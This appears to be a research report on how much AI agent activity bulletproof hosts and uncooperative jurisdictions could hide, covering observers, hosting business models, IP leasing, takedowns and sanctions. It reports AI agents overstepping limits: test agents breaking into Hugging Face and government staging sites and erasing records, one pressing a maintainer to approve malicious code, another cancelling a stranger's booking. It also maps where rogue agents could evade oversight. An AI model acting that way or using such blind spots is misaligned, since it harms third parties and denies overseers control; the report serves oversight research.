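# How much AI agent activity bulletproof hosts and non-cooperating jurisdictions could hide

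## Who can see an AI agent at work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It runs on a computer that belongs to the person using the agent, a company that rents out servers, or a hacking victim. Companies that rent out servers, called hosting providers or hosts, can look up who pays for a machine, see roughly what it is doing, and switch it off. This makes them important to anyone trying to track rogue agents, which are AI agents that act outside the control and against the intentions of their developer and operator.

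A bulletproof host knowingly tolerates abuse and ignores or deflects complaints about its customers. Other hosts run ordinary businesses in non-cooperating jurisdictions, countries that in practice do not give hosting data to US, EU or allied authorities when asked. Several other parties could also notice an agent, so how much agent activity these hosts could hide depends on who else is watching.

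### The parts of a running agent

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a second program gives it a goal, carries out the actions its replies call for, such as opening a page or running a command, and feeds back the results. This cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it. Running a trained model to produce output, such as each of these replies, is called inference, and it uses most of an agent's computing power. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run them.

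The parts can sit on different machines, in different countries, under different owners, so the view of an agent is usually split.

| Part of the agent | Who is placed to see it | What that party can see |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The company that serves the model, often its developer | Every prompt and reply, if it keeps them |
| Directing program | The operator, and a host that inspects its machines | Running processes, commands, files |
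| Storage | The host or a separate storage company | Volume and times of access, and the contents if nobody has encrypted them |
| Network connection | The host and the carriers beyond it | Which addresses exchange data, when and how much |
| Payment | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Who paid whom and how much, seldom what for |
| Sites the agent acts on | Each site's operator | Requests to that site and the address they came from |
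| Public leftovers | Outside researchers | Posts, leaked files, exposed servers, visits to decoys |

The company serving the model can see the most of what an agent does. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, call this company the deployer. It generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, whereas a flight-booking site has access only to the requests the agent sends it. Chan and colleagues thought deployers probably covered a substantial fraction of all agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them. That reasoning is weaker now that people can run agents without a deployer, using open-weight models like those discussed in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which need only one or two rented processors. Even a deployer may not keep records. Chan and colleagues found that cloud companies offered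 some customers model access without logging, though automatic checks still screened the text for abuse as it passed through. Google's version kept records for 72 hours.

Who can see an agent's activity depends on where each part of it runs. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether open sources could reveal AI systems outside human control, describes four arrangements. When a company runs an agent in its own cloud account, the model provider logs the inference, the company logs the tool use, and an outsider sees almost nothing unless somebody leaves a dashboard exposed. When a software vendor builds the agent into a product, the vendor can compare behaviour across all its clients, and each client gets a filtered report on its own activity. With a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, commands and files stay on the user's machine, while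 every reasoning step goes to Anthropic's servers. When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, there is no billing relationship, no third party can watch the inference, and almost no traces are visible from outside.

The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed rated traffic to companies that sell inference above the other external signals, because an agent that needs a frontier model has to send its reasoning to those companies. But so much ordinary software now sends similar traffic that volume alone is weak evidence of an agent, and an agent that uses an open-weight model instead never produces this signal.

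Carriers see only the outline of a machine's activity, such as which addresses it connects to, when, and how much data it transfers. The security company Darktrace's *when ai infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a case that shows roughly how much analysts can infer from this. Its analysts watched a rented machine, which relayed requests to AI models, download 3.42 megabytes from an outside address and, minutes later, connect to a cryptocurrency mining pool. They concluded that someone had taken over the machine, but without its logs they could not confirm how the miner had started. An agent would be harder to identify than a miner, because its connections may look like a person browsing.

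Payments are weak evidence of agent activity. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could generate 5 million tokens (word fragments) of output a day for about $75. That is too little to alarm a card company, and an agent running on stolen computing power makes no payments at all. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports a scan on November 10, 2026 in which the security firm Rapid7 examined 7,675 servers running Ollama, a program for operating open-weight models, that their owners had left open to the internet. Rapid7 found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of them. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, but once that setting is changed it requires no login, so a stranger can run models at the owner's expense. Germany led the country count, ahead of China and the United States. Stolen inference can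 therefore run in countries that answer every request for data, on machines whose owners are unaware of it.

Outside researchers rely on data that others leave publicly accessible. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, spent 48 hours examining public data about OpenAI agents that had probed Australian government and other websites. They established that the agents had got into staging environments, the private copies of a site that its developers use for testing. But some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, and the team could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

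### Addresses, networks and complaints

When a site notices something odd, the first clue is normally an IP address, the number other machines use to send data to a given machine (203.0.113.7, for example). The site's logs record the address each request came from. An address identifies a connection and only indirectly a person. Hosts reassign addresses from one customer to the next, many machines can share one address, and if the traffic passed through an intermediary, the site has only the intermediary's address.

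Regional registries allot IP addresses to organisations in blocks. An autonomous system is a network under one operator that announces its own blocks to other networks. The announcement tells neighbouring networks to send traffic for those addresses its way, and they pass the message along, which is how data is routed across the internet. Announcements have to be public to work, so anyone can look up which autonomous system currently carries an address, even if the registration behind it is stale or false.

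Most hosts get some of their servers, addresses or internet connections from another company, called an upstream provider, which may have upstream providers of its own. Companies further up the chain know less about any one customer but have more power over the host, since they can cut it off. They typically hold flow records, which summarize a connection by listing its addresses, times, volume and ports (numbers that mark which service on a machine the connection is for), without its content.

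An abuse complaint is a message, usually an email to a contact that the network publishes for the purpose, reporting that a certain address did something harmful at a certain time. Only the host can match the address and time to a customer account, and a responsible host then asks the customer for an explanation or suspends the service. If the host does nothing, the complainant can try the upstream provider. The process depends on these companies' willingness to act, so a site owner who has caught an agent doing something harmful may still learn nothing about where it runs or who, if anyone, is operating it.

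### Seeing and sharing

A cooperative observer is a party that can see some of an agent's activity and will share what it sees with those trying to track rogue agents. A party can easily meet one condition without the other. A bulletproof host may have access to an agent's entire disk and tell nobody, while a website willing to report agents has nothing to share about one that never visits it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, met both conditions in July 2026, when it detected an intrusion, recognised that an autonomous agent system was behind it and disclosed this publicly (The Debrief, 2026).

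The blind spot is the activity that no cooperative observer sees, even if others see it. An action is outside the blind spot if at least one cooperative observer sees it, although a single line in one site's log is weak evidence. Three failures can leave activity in the blind spot, or let it go unnoticed even though it is visible.

Sometimes nobody sees an AI agent at work. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* describes 98 servers that ran a popular web interface for AI models without requiring a login. Intruders had compromised 45 of them, another 33 showed signs of compromise, and multiple infected servers stayed online for more than a year. The intruders had installed ordinary malware, but an agent would have gone unnoticed in the same way. The owners could have looked at any time, and that is probably the usual situation, since machines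 that nobody can inspect must be rare.

Some parties that can see an agent's activity don't share what they see. A bulletproof host has the customer's account, payments and processes on its own systems, but if a site owner emails to report an IP address, the host might simply delete the email. Others may stay silent without any criminal motive. A software vendor that can compare an agent's behaviour across hundreds of clients, for example, may say nothing because it owes those clients confidentiality.

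Sometimes people also see an agent without recognising it. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, OpenAI staff dealing with a server outage wiped a message board that the company's test agents had improvised on its systems, without knowing that the board existed. Agents are hard to recognise even with full access to a machine, because an agent may be just a short script that calls a model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector for office computers that reads the list of running processes, the open connections, the recently looked-up site names, the system settings and the files. Its premise is that each signal is weak and ambiguous alone, and that agents become observable only when several signals point to the same software and the same remote service. A carrier has access to roughly one of these five signals.

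Any estimate of unseen agent activity has to distinguish activity that nobody monitors from activity that a host has records of but won't disclose. A treaty that compelled every host to answer requests would do nothing about unmonitored servers, and little about agents that look like scripts. Bulletproof hosts and non-cooperating jurisdictions mainly hide activity by refusing requests for records. They may also reduce how much is recorded, since a host that prefers not to know what its customers do has little reason to keep logs.

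### Rogue, criminal and commercial agents

The share of activity that stays hidden probably differs between kinds of agent, because the people behind them, if there are any, want different things. A business that uses an agent to answer customers or write code generally buys inference from a known company under its own name. Much of what the agent does is invisible to the public, but there is an account, a contract and someone to contact. That remains true when the agent oversteps. Axios reports that an Australian man asked an assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class, and the agent found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's place. Whether or not that counts as going rogue, it was always clear whose agent it was.

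Criminals have strong reasons to use parties that won't disclose what they see. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, with about 74 tools for scanning, breaking in, stealing credentials and running networks of hijacked machines. For its reasoning, it used other people's models, reached through exposed servers or stolen keys, which kept its operators anonymous and spared them a ban. When an agent uses a stolen key, the model provider still receives every prompt but attributes it to the key's owner. Symantec's researchers caught the agent because one of the unprotected AI services it tried to exploit was their decoy.

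A rogue agent has no operator to arrange hosting for it. To settle on an outside host, it would have to find one, obtain an account or break in, and keep paying or stealing. Several writers object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that it excuses companies, since OpenAI's agents apparently faced no restriction against getting into outside servers. The first objection doesn't apply to a definition based on control and the developer's intentions, which makes no claim about minds. Higgins's objection is stronger, because it is harder to show that an agent acted against its developer's intentions if nobody told it to stay out.

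The large rogue episodes that became public in 2026 all seem to have started in test systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* recounts that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal OpenAI safety test, and the review that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in September concerned internet access "during training and evaluation". Scientific American reported another case, in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic from an agent that was pressing a software maintainer to approve malicious code. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's headlines into a breakout from a test, a misconfigured test, a weakness in how a coding tool handed work to its host machine, and a controlled study with a decoy. None of the four involves an agent running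 on a server that its developer cannot reach. In the test episodes, the developer or tester had records it could check, however late, so those episodes are a poor guide to what anyone would learn from a host that refuses to share its records.

In October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) classed breaking in and breaking out as things that have happened and full escape as still hypothetical. No case of a rogue agent settled on an uncooperative host appears to have surfaced between then and early December. That is weak evidence that there are none, because a bulletproof host would not report such a tenant, and Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the systems can do. Statements of this kind also go out of date fast. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June that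 no real-world loss-of-control incident had been confirmed, and Hugging Face's disclosure came the following month. For now, most of what is known about operating from an uncooperative host comes from its human customers.

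## How bulletproof hosting works

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in *"Bulletproof" hosting providers* (2025), calls the word "bulletproof" pure marketing, since authorities can disrupt these hosts like any others. How well a host can protect its customers by refusing to act on complaints depends on who owns the servers, IP addresses and internet connection it uses.

A bulletproof host may run its own network, resell servers that belong to ordinary providers, or run a marketplace where other merchants list such servers. The type of host determines who receives an abuse complaint, such as an email from a shop owner whose website has logged thousands of password guesses from one address.

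### A host with its own network

The oldest kind of bulletproof host owns everything from the building to the virtual servers it rents out (shares of a physical machine that each work like a separate computer). *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) describes a long-running Dutch example. Its key staff ran the data centre themselves, its IP addresses came directly from the European registry and rarely changed, and it connected to several of the largest carriers. Arnold writes for Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists of addresses and networks linked to spam and cybercrime.

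The shop owner's email goes straight to the host, which may delete it or stall. Some hosts demand onerous paperwork before they will consider a takedown request, according to *Bulletproof Defense*, guidance published in November 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting*, an older analysis by Kropotov, McArdle and Yarochkin for the security company Trend Micro, describes others that warn the customer, move the customer's server to addresses in another country, and assure the complainant that they have dealt with the problem.

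The shop owner can then complain to the host's carriers. The American host McColo lost its connection this way in 2008. But Kropotov and colleagues found that some hosts get their connection from a company that the hosts' owners also control. When complaints pile up, the owners close that company and give its addresses to a new one. The closure looks like a proper response to the complainant.

When a bulletproof host owns its data centre, only the host can see inside the machines. That would make this the best arrangement for hiding an agent if such hosts weren't also the easiest to find. All the abuse comes from one network, which other networks can block without cutting off many innocent customers. According to Arnold, owning a data centre has become a liability because the host can't move quickly when investigators close in. After a police raid in 2020, the Dutch host removed most of the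 malware and phishing from its network, and it has since largely kept to pirated content and similar material. Hosts of this kind survive mainly where law enforcement is less effective, most notably in Russia.

### A host that resells ordinary servers

Many ordinary hosting companies rent out servers in bulk, at a discount, to resellers who find their own customers. Most resellers are small, honest businesses, often with only one or a few staff. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) showed how easily dishonest ones could sign up. The researchers applied to two providers as a reseller under an invented identity, and both supplied servers within days after minimal checks.

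A bulletproof reseller benefits from its supplier's reputation. Its customers' addresses are mixed in with those of thousands of legitimate businesses, so a network that blocked the supplier would also lose a lot of wanted traffic. CISA and its partners give this as a main reason why blocking whole autonomous systems often fails.

The shop owner's complaint now reaches a legitimate company, which probably reads it. But Alrwais and colleagues found that many of the cheaper providers left their resellers to handle complaints. The provider forwards the email to the reseller, which is the bulletproof host and ignores it. If complaints keep coming, the provider may close the reseller's account, but the reseller can open another elsewhere. The researchers could follow some resellers from provider to provider because those resellers registered again with similar contact details.

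The provider owns the server and could switch it off, but it leaves that decision to the reseller because the reseller is formally both its customer and the party responsible for whatever happens on the server.

Between December 2015 and August 2016, Alrwais and colleagues classed 39,000 blocks of IP addresses as malicious. The blocks were spread over 3,200 autonomous systems, but more than half were in just 50 of them. The researchers picked out the blocks with a program trained on known cases, and warned that the resulting set was probably incomplete and possibly biased. The set also could only include blocks that a provider had publicly registered as passed on to a customer.

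### A marketplace

MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica, sold abuse-tolerant servers through a web shop and had no autonomous system or IP addresses of its own. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs its business from servers that Dutch and Thai police seized in May 2018. Fourteen outside merchants supplied nearly all of its abuse-tolerant servers. They copied offers from the websites of ordinary hosting companies, added a markup, and selected which of twelve kinds of abuse were allowed. Customers saw only MaxiDed's brand and paid in advance. The merchant rented the server from the upstream provider only after the customer had paid and MaxiDed had taken 20% of the sale.

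The shop owner's complaint goes to the upstream provider, because the address is in its name. The provider contacts its customer, the merchant, who in most cases looked like any other retail buyer. The merchant deals with MaxiDed's customer through MaxiDed's ticket system. In one ticket, a customer reported that their server was down after an upstream provider had cut off its address. The reply included a new address and a request not to abuse it. The customer explained that they had been running a spam tool, which the package allowed, and got permission to carry on. They then asked for and received a clean installation, because the server had also held software for controlling hijacked machines and flooding websites with traffic. In another ticket, a customer whose server had been suspended after complaints was offered the chance to have it restored for a $300 "abuse fee".

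The upstream provider was again the honest party that could act, and it often ended a lease early. But it never learned who the real customer was, because only MaxiDed had that person's contact and payment details. The shop owner might see the password guessing stop and conclude that the complaint had worked, while the customer continued from a different address.

Noroozian and colleagues doubted that "bulletproof" was still the right word and suggested "agile abuse enabler" instead. MaxiDed didn't protect servers from being shut down. Customers bore that risk, got no refund, and treated servers as disposable.

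### Shell companies, leased addresses and reseller chains

Hosts can make any of these arrangements harder to trace by splitting them among more companies. Arnold says most of the hosts that Spamhaus tracks are now split up this way. Arnold contrasts the Dutch host that owned everything with a defunct host whose servers were also in the Netherlands. The second host's legal owner was a disposable US company with anonymous directors. The host kept its servers in another firm's data centre (colocation), got its connection through that firm's reseller service and a decoy carrier, and leased IP addresses from several brokers.

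Arnold outlines what can happen to a complaint in such a chain. The data centre operator refers the complainant to the colocation customer, who says it only runs the hardware and refers them to the server's owner. The owner says it rents out virtual machines and has only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet for the tenant. The carrier says it only routes traffic. Each of these replies may be true. But the same people may control several of the companies, in which case a request for records alerts the suspect. Spamhaus knows of cases where a company in the chain passed police requests on to the people running the bulletproof host, and Arnold concludes that investigators can't trust data from such companies.

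A shell company, which exists mostly on paper, can sign the contract for a server or a network connection, and its owners can abandon it once it attracts attention. Arnold (2026), in *Bulletproof Hosting*, reports that registrations of these companies have shifted from Belize, Panama and the Seychelles towards the United Kingdom and certain US states, where a new company looks less suspicious to a supplier making a superficial check. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how one host's network passed to a new brand under a Dutch company in the nearly two weeks between a leak about coming EU sanctions and the sanctions themselves. The Dutch company reached the internet through a single carrier. Getting a new autonomous system number, which identifies a network on the internet, takes two to five business days, according to CISA and its partners. The host can then announce its old IP addresses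 under the new number.

Addresses are harder to get than companies. The global pool of IPv4 addresses, the older and still dominant kind, ran out in 2011. By February 2025, an organisation in Europe had to wait 498 days for a small block from the registry (Degen, Du et al., 2025, *From Scarcity to Opportunity*). The shortage created a market in which holders lease out spare blocks, usually through a broker and for as little as a month. The block remains registered to the holder, and the lessee's name need not appear in any public record.

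A complaint about a leased address may therefore reach a company that has no control over the server and has never seen it. Kennedy checked 50 leased blocks and reported the results in *Discussion*, a message to the group that debates address policy for Europe's registry. Only 26% of the blocks had an abuse contact, and more than half of the records did not identify who was operating the addresses.

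Leasing is common, and most of it is probably harmless. *Sublet Your Subnet* (Du, Fontugne and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 4.1% of all advertised IPv4 blocks were on lease in April 2024, and Kennedy cites an estimate of 6.1% for February 2025. The difference between these estimates may exaggerate the growth, since *The Threat Landscape of IP Leasing in the RPKI Era* (Li, Xu and Chung) counted a rise from about 35,000 leased blocks to 45,000 over four years. Degen and colleagues found that leased blocks were 2.89 times as likely as others to be on a blocklist in February 2025, but well under 1% of leased blocks were on the most cautious list they used.

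All these layers depend on suppliers, which Spamhaus calls facilitators. In a 2026 article, Arnold singles out address brokers and carriers as the best places to apply pressure, because a host needs both, can't easily do their job itself, and has a limited number to choose from. Spamhaus puts a facilitator's own networks on its blocklist if it keeps serving bulletproof hosts, and Arnold writes that even the most stubborn eventually give in. That is Spamhaus's judgement of its own method, but a carrier that serves several hosts could cut them all off at once. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes a German carrier whose connections to several suspect networks have put it at the centre of a debate about due diligence.

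Cutting off a host doesn't reveal what its customers were doing. A carrier that drops a host loses whatever view it had of the host's traffic, and the customers may reappear elsewhere. The advice from CISA and its partners is also mainly about keeping such hosts out. They ask internet providers to verify new customers' identity and bank details, share lists of malicious addresses, and agree on a code of conduct, perhaps with a fixed period, such as 90 days, for blocking a network's malicious addresses. Better identity checks would give an upstream provider a name to hand over but wouldn't show what was running on the server.

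### Inside MaxiDed's database

Outsiders usually have to guess at a bulletproof host's size and customers, but MaxiDed's database let Noroozian and colleagues measure both from January 2011 to May 2018. They had good reason to trust the data, which matched what police had intercepted during more than two years of wiretapping. Prices in a sample of over 50 offers also agreed with those on the suppliers' websites.

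Merchants on MaxiDed offered 56,113 server packages over the years, of which 14,931 explicitly allowed some abuse. Customers bought only 3,066 of these abuse-tolerant packages, in 9,439 orders, so a shortage of willing suppliers did not limit the business. Two merchants accounted for 89% of the abuse-tolerant packages and about 70% of the sales. About 6,800 customers bought servers, and 66% of them bought at least one that allowed abuse. At its peak MaxiDed managed 1,620 active servers, including ordinary ones. It was a large host for this market. When it closed, it offered 2,921 abuse-tolerant packages, while the five competitors that Noroozian and colleagues compared it with each offered between 3 and 55.

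Servers cost only a little more when the host allowed abuse. The median price of a virtual server was $35 a month with abuse allowed and $25 without. For a dedicated server, which is a whole physical machine, it was $146 with abuse allowed and $95 without. Prices were higher for riskier kinds of abuse. The table counts each server under the riskiest activity its package allowed.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Servers cut off early |
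|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 15.7% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18.2% |
| Chained VPNs (relays that hide a user's address), servers for large-scale file sharing | $55 | 90 days | 23.0% |
| Gambling, forum spam, counterfeit medicines, ignoring copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 19.6% |
| Scanning the internet for open machines | $164 | 46 days | 15.4% |
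| Forging the source address of traffic, typically for flooding attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19.2% |

The shop's list was incomplete. Staff told customers in private chats that they also allowed malware and control servers for hijacked machines, which they didn't want to advertise.

Most servers of every kind ran undisturbed until their leases ended. Upstream providers cut off about 19% of them early, and no more than 23% in any group. These figures understate how quickly the riskiest customers lost their servers. Those customers chose short leases, so a similar share of them were cut off in about a third of the time. Servers leased on terms that prohibited abuse were cut off only slightly less often, because some customers broke those terms.

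MaxiDed took in $3.4 million. After paying merchants and suppliers and writing off debts, it had about $280,000 left to cover staff, offices and equipment. By this measure it lost money in 2017 and 2018. Its owners earned far more, around $4.4 million, from a file-sharing service they ran on servers from their own marketplace, which was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. Noroozian and colleagues inferred from the thin margins that even slightly higher costs might put such a marketplace out of business. The file-sharing service weakens that argument, because owners who need cheap servers for a lucrative business may keep an unprofitable marketplace going.

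MaxiDed's customers used 20 payment methods. The payment service WebMoney brought in $1.49 million and Bitcoin $1.32 million. PayPal became harder to use from 2015, and by early 2018 MaxiDed had dropped it and added several cryptocurrencies.

### How much the blocklists flagged

Noroozian and colleagues also compared MaxiDed's addresses and domains with six industry lists of phishing, malware, spam and servers that control hijacked machines. They report the number of matches for each list but not how far the lists overlap, so the total can only be given as a range. The low end of each range below is the count from the single list with the most matches, and the high end is the sum of all the lists, which assumes no overlap.

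| Year | Addresses in use | Share flagged | Domains hosted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 985 | 8.6–13.0% | 3,378 | 6.0–9.8% |
| 2017 | 906 | 4.4–7.9% | 3,573 | 19.5–24.0% |
| 2018 (to the takedown in May) | 145 | 13.8% | 280 | 7.9–11.8% |

The lists flagged at most about one in seven of MaxiDed's addresses and one in four of its domains in any year. Not everything MaxiDed hosted was abusive, so the unflagged share overstates how much abuse the lists missed. A third of its customers never bought an abuse-tolerant server, and much of the demand was for file sharing and VPNs, which these lists don't cover. Some lists also had no data for some years, and the 2018 figures are based on few cases.

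The figures are more useful for showing the limits of such lists, which record only harm that somebody noticed and reported. The count also relies on records of which domains had pointed to MaxiDed's addresses, so it may miss servers that never had a domain. An AI agent doesn't need a domain, and if it sends no spam and hosts no malware, there is nothing for these lists to record.

### Servers in other companies' data centres

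MaxiDed's servers belonged to 394 upstream providers, which Noroozian and colleagues describe as legitimate hosting companies. Fifteen of these hosted half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold, and 57 hosted 80%. Much bulletproof capacity therefore sits in data centres whose owners are not involved in the scheme and could inspect the machines if they knew which ones.

How much a company that supplies a bulletproof host can observe depends on what it provides. A company that rents out virtual servers controls the software that runs them, and can usually copy a tenant's disk and memory. One that rents out whole machines can watch the traffic and shut the machines off, though encryption may keep it from reading the disks. If the customer brings their own hardware, the data centre may provide little more than power and a network connection. Any of these companies could agree to share what it observes,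 subject to its contracts and the law, without the bulletproof host's consent.

It is hard to know where to look for bulletproof hosting. Among the 57 main upstream providers, Noroozian and colleagues picked 22 reputable ones, which they thought most likely to keep proper public records, and checked ten servers at each. For 76% of these 220 servers, no public record showed that the provider had passed the address on to anyone, so from outside they looked like the provider's own. The other records named some reseller, but none named MaxiDed. The providers saw a paying customer with nothing obviously wrong, and only a seized database showed which 15 companies mattered most.

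An upstream provider learns that something is wrong with a particular server mainly through complaints, which depend on a victim noticing. The shop's owner could find an address to report because the password guesses appeared in the shop's log. An agent that calls a model and writes code all day might give nobody a reason to complain. In that case, the upstream provider's not knowing about the agent matters more than the bulletproof host's refusal to act on complaints.

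Investigators may also be unable to get answers from a legitimate company because of where it is. MaxiDed's abuse-tolerant servers were most often in Moldova, followed by Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands. A Dutch provider and a Russian one may be equally unaware of a tenant, but US or EU investigators are much more likely to get an answer from the Dutch one.

### What may have changed since 2018

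Bulletproof hosts still depend on legitimate companies, as MaxiDed did. CISA and its partners wrote in 2025 that these hosts increasingly resell capacity leased or stolen from providers that may not know it, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the same practice. The numbers are less reliable because they come from one company, though a large one, and its dollar prices are at least eight years old.

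Early cut-offs may be more common now, at least in some places. Arnold (2026), in *Botnet Spotlight*, reports that some legitimate but heavily abused networks got better in late 2025 at removing servers that control hijacked machines. But a cut-off may matter less than it did. Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* describes hosts that avoid the risks of physical servers and can quickly reroute traffic after a seizure.

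Some selling has moved to the messaging service Telegram. Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026), in *A Bulletproof Business*, used a program to sort 1.1 million messages from 167 criminal groups and channels, dating from January 2023 to March 2025. It classed about 207,000 as advertising servers, mailing systems or similar services, and nearly 38% of those as claiming to be bulletproof. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, roughly three in four of the bulletproof labels were right. Half of the advertising was in one community, but it came from 2,010 accounts, the ten busiest of which posted only 18%. So there may be many more sellers than MaxiDed's fourteen merchants, although one seller can have several accounts. The number of advertisements is also a poor guide to the number of servers behind them.

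Address leasing has probably done the most to make bulletproof hosts harder to locate. MaxiDed's customers used addresses that came with the server, so a lookup at least led to the company whose data centre held the machine. Hosts that lease addresses separately can keep them when they move. Netcraft's *Fibergrid* describes a current host that uses stolen African address space together with shell companies and front networks. In cases like these, the public record may lead to a broker or to a company that no longer exists, so an investigator first has to find out which data centre to ask.

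## What takedowns revealed and what came back afterwards

A takedown is any action meant to stop a host from operating. Carriers can disconnect its network, police can seize its servers and arrest its staff, governments can sanction it, and a court can take away its website address. Outsiders can rarely learn what a bulletproof host was hiding except through a takedown. In the months afterwards, they can also see how easily its customers move to another host.

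What investigators learn depends mostly on whether they seize the host's machines. Police who seize a server can try to copy its disks, but a carrier that disconnects a host gets none of its records and may prompt the host to wipe them.

### Disconnection by carriers

The Russian Business Network was a St Petersburg host that Intel 471 counts among the pioneers of bulletproof hosting. Carriers began to drop it in the autumn of 2007, after researchers and journalists linked it to phishing and malware, and in early November its network disappeared from the internet. Addresses connected with it soon appeared in East Asia but were gone within days. It is unclear how much of this was due to the carriers and how much to the owners abandoning a network that had become too well known. The effect is hard to measure because the customers scattered.

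The shutdown of McColo, a host in San Jose, California, allowed a much clearer measurement a year later. McColo's customers ran control servers there, which sent spam instructions to hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers elsewhere. On November 11, 2008, the carriers Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric cut McColo off after Brian Krebs, then a reporter at The Washington Post, showed them evidence collected by researchers. Estimates of the drop in worldwide spam ranged from half to three-quarters. Google's mail-filtering service measured a drop of about 70%, and the spam volume it measured returned to its earlier level in the second half of March 2009, a little over four months later.

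The spammers had started to recover well before that. Four days after the disconnection, McColo got back online for about half a day through another carrier. The operators of Rustock, a network of hijacked machines, used that time to move control of it to servers in Russia. Machines in another network, Srizbi, were programmed to look for new controllers at a changing series of domain names. The security company FireEye registered those names before Srizbi's operators could, but gave up after about two weeks because of the cost, and the operators regained control.

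The fall in spam after McColo was disconnected showed how much of the world's spam had depended on one company, even though the disconnection gave investigators none of its disks. Researchers could see this only because mail filters everywhere were already counting spam, so disconnecting a host reveals nothing about customers whose activity nobody counts.

### Seizure of servers

On October 27, 2026, Dutch police seized about 50 servers from a data centre in the province of Limburg (DutchNews.nl, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*, 2026), but did not name the host. The same day, US authorities announced that they had seized the domain name of Virtualine, a Russian-speaking bulletproof host. *Police Seize Virtualine Bulletproof Service Tied to Ransomware and StealC*, Capstone Technologies Group's summary of reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, identifies the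 Limburg servers as Virtualine's and adds that hundreds of virtual servers went offline with them.

Police also obtained information on more than 3,000 customers. The host had advertised complete anonymity, according to Nieuws.nl's *Politie neemt servers in beslag bij internationaal onderzoek* (2026). But a host has to know which account paid for which server, so some customer records exist whatever it promises. Since there were many more customers than virtual servers in Limburg, the data probably also covers former customers or people whose servers were elsewhere. Such records may contain little more than an email address, a cryptocurrency wallet and a false name, but they still let police link accounts to each other and to payments.

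Two weeks later, European police dismantled more than 100 servers used by StealC, a program that steals passwords. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that German investigators had traced the servers to Virtualine. Police and Microsoft had already disrupted StealC in June, so its operators had rebuilt it within five months. The November action was part of a wider operation against three kinds of malware. Investigators in that operation found copies of 6.4 million stolen logins from more than 40,000 victims, but police made no arrests.

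The timing suggests that the Virtualine seizure helped investigators find StealC's new servers, but the German statement, as Martin relays it, does not say which evidence led to them. Payments offered at least one other route to the servers. According to Capstone Technologies Group, the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs had found payments from StealC to Virtualine during 2026.

Police could seize the Limburg servers because they were in the Netherlands. The police withheld the data centre's location because it also housed legitimate customers' machines. MaxiDed's servers were also in ordinary companies' data centres. Much of the evidence about a Russian-speaking host may therefore be in countries where police can collect it.

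### Sanctions

Sanctions bar people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with a host, and freeze any property it has there. Governments use them to scare off the carriers, address brokers and payment companies the host needs. Sanctions don't give anyone access to the host's records. American companies must report any property they freeze, but those reports are likely to reveal a bank balance or a contract, not what ran on the servers.

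Western governments sanctioned four well-known hosts in 2025. The first was Zservers, which the US, the UK and Australia accused in February of supporting the ransomware gang LockBit. Dutch police seized 127 of its servers the same week (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). The seizure gave police machines to examine, which sanctions alone would not have done. It is unclear what happened to the rest of Zservers' network.

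The EU sanctioned Stark Industries in May 2025 for enabling Russian cyber operations. According to Krebs on Security, Stark's network moved to a new Dutch-run brand just before the sanctions. Dutch investigators also said that another company had taken over the infrastructure, though Martin says this happened after the sanctions. Either way, the network kept running for about a year after it dropped the Stark name. In May 2026, Dutch police arrested two men and seized 800 servers in an investigation of infrastructure linked to Stark.

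Aeza, a Russian host that the US Treasury sanctioned on July 1, 2025, responded in a similar way. In November, the Treasury also sanctioned Hypercore, a British company it described as a front that Aeza had used to move its internet addresses after the July sanctions. The Treasury therefore knew of the move within five months. A host that keeps its old addresses is fairly easy to follow to a new name because address announcements are public.

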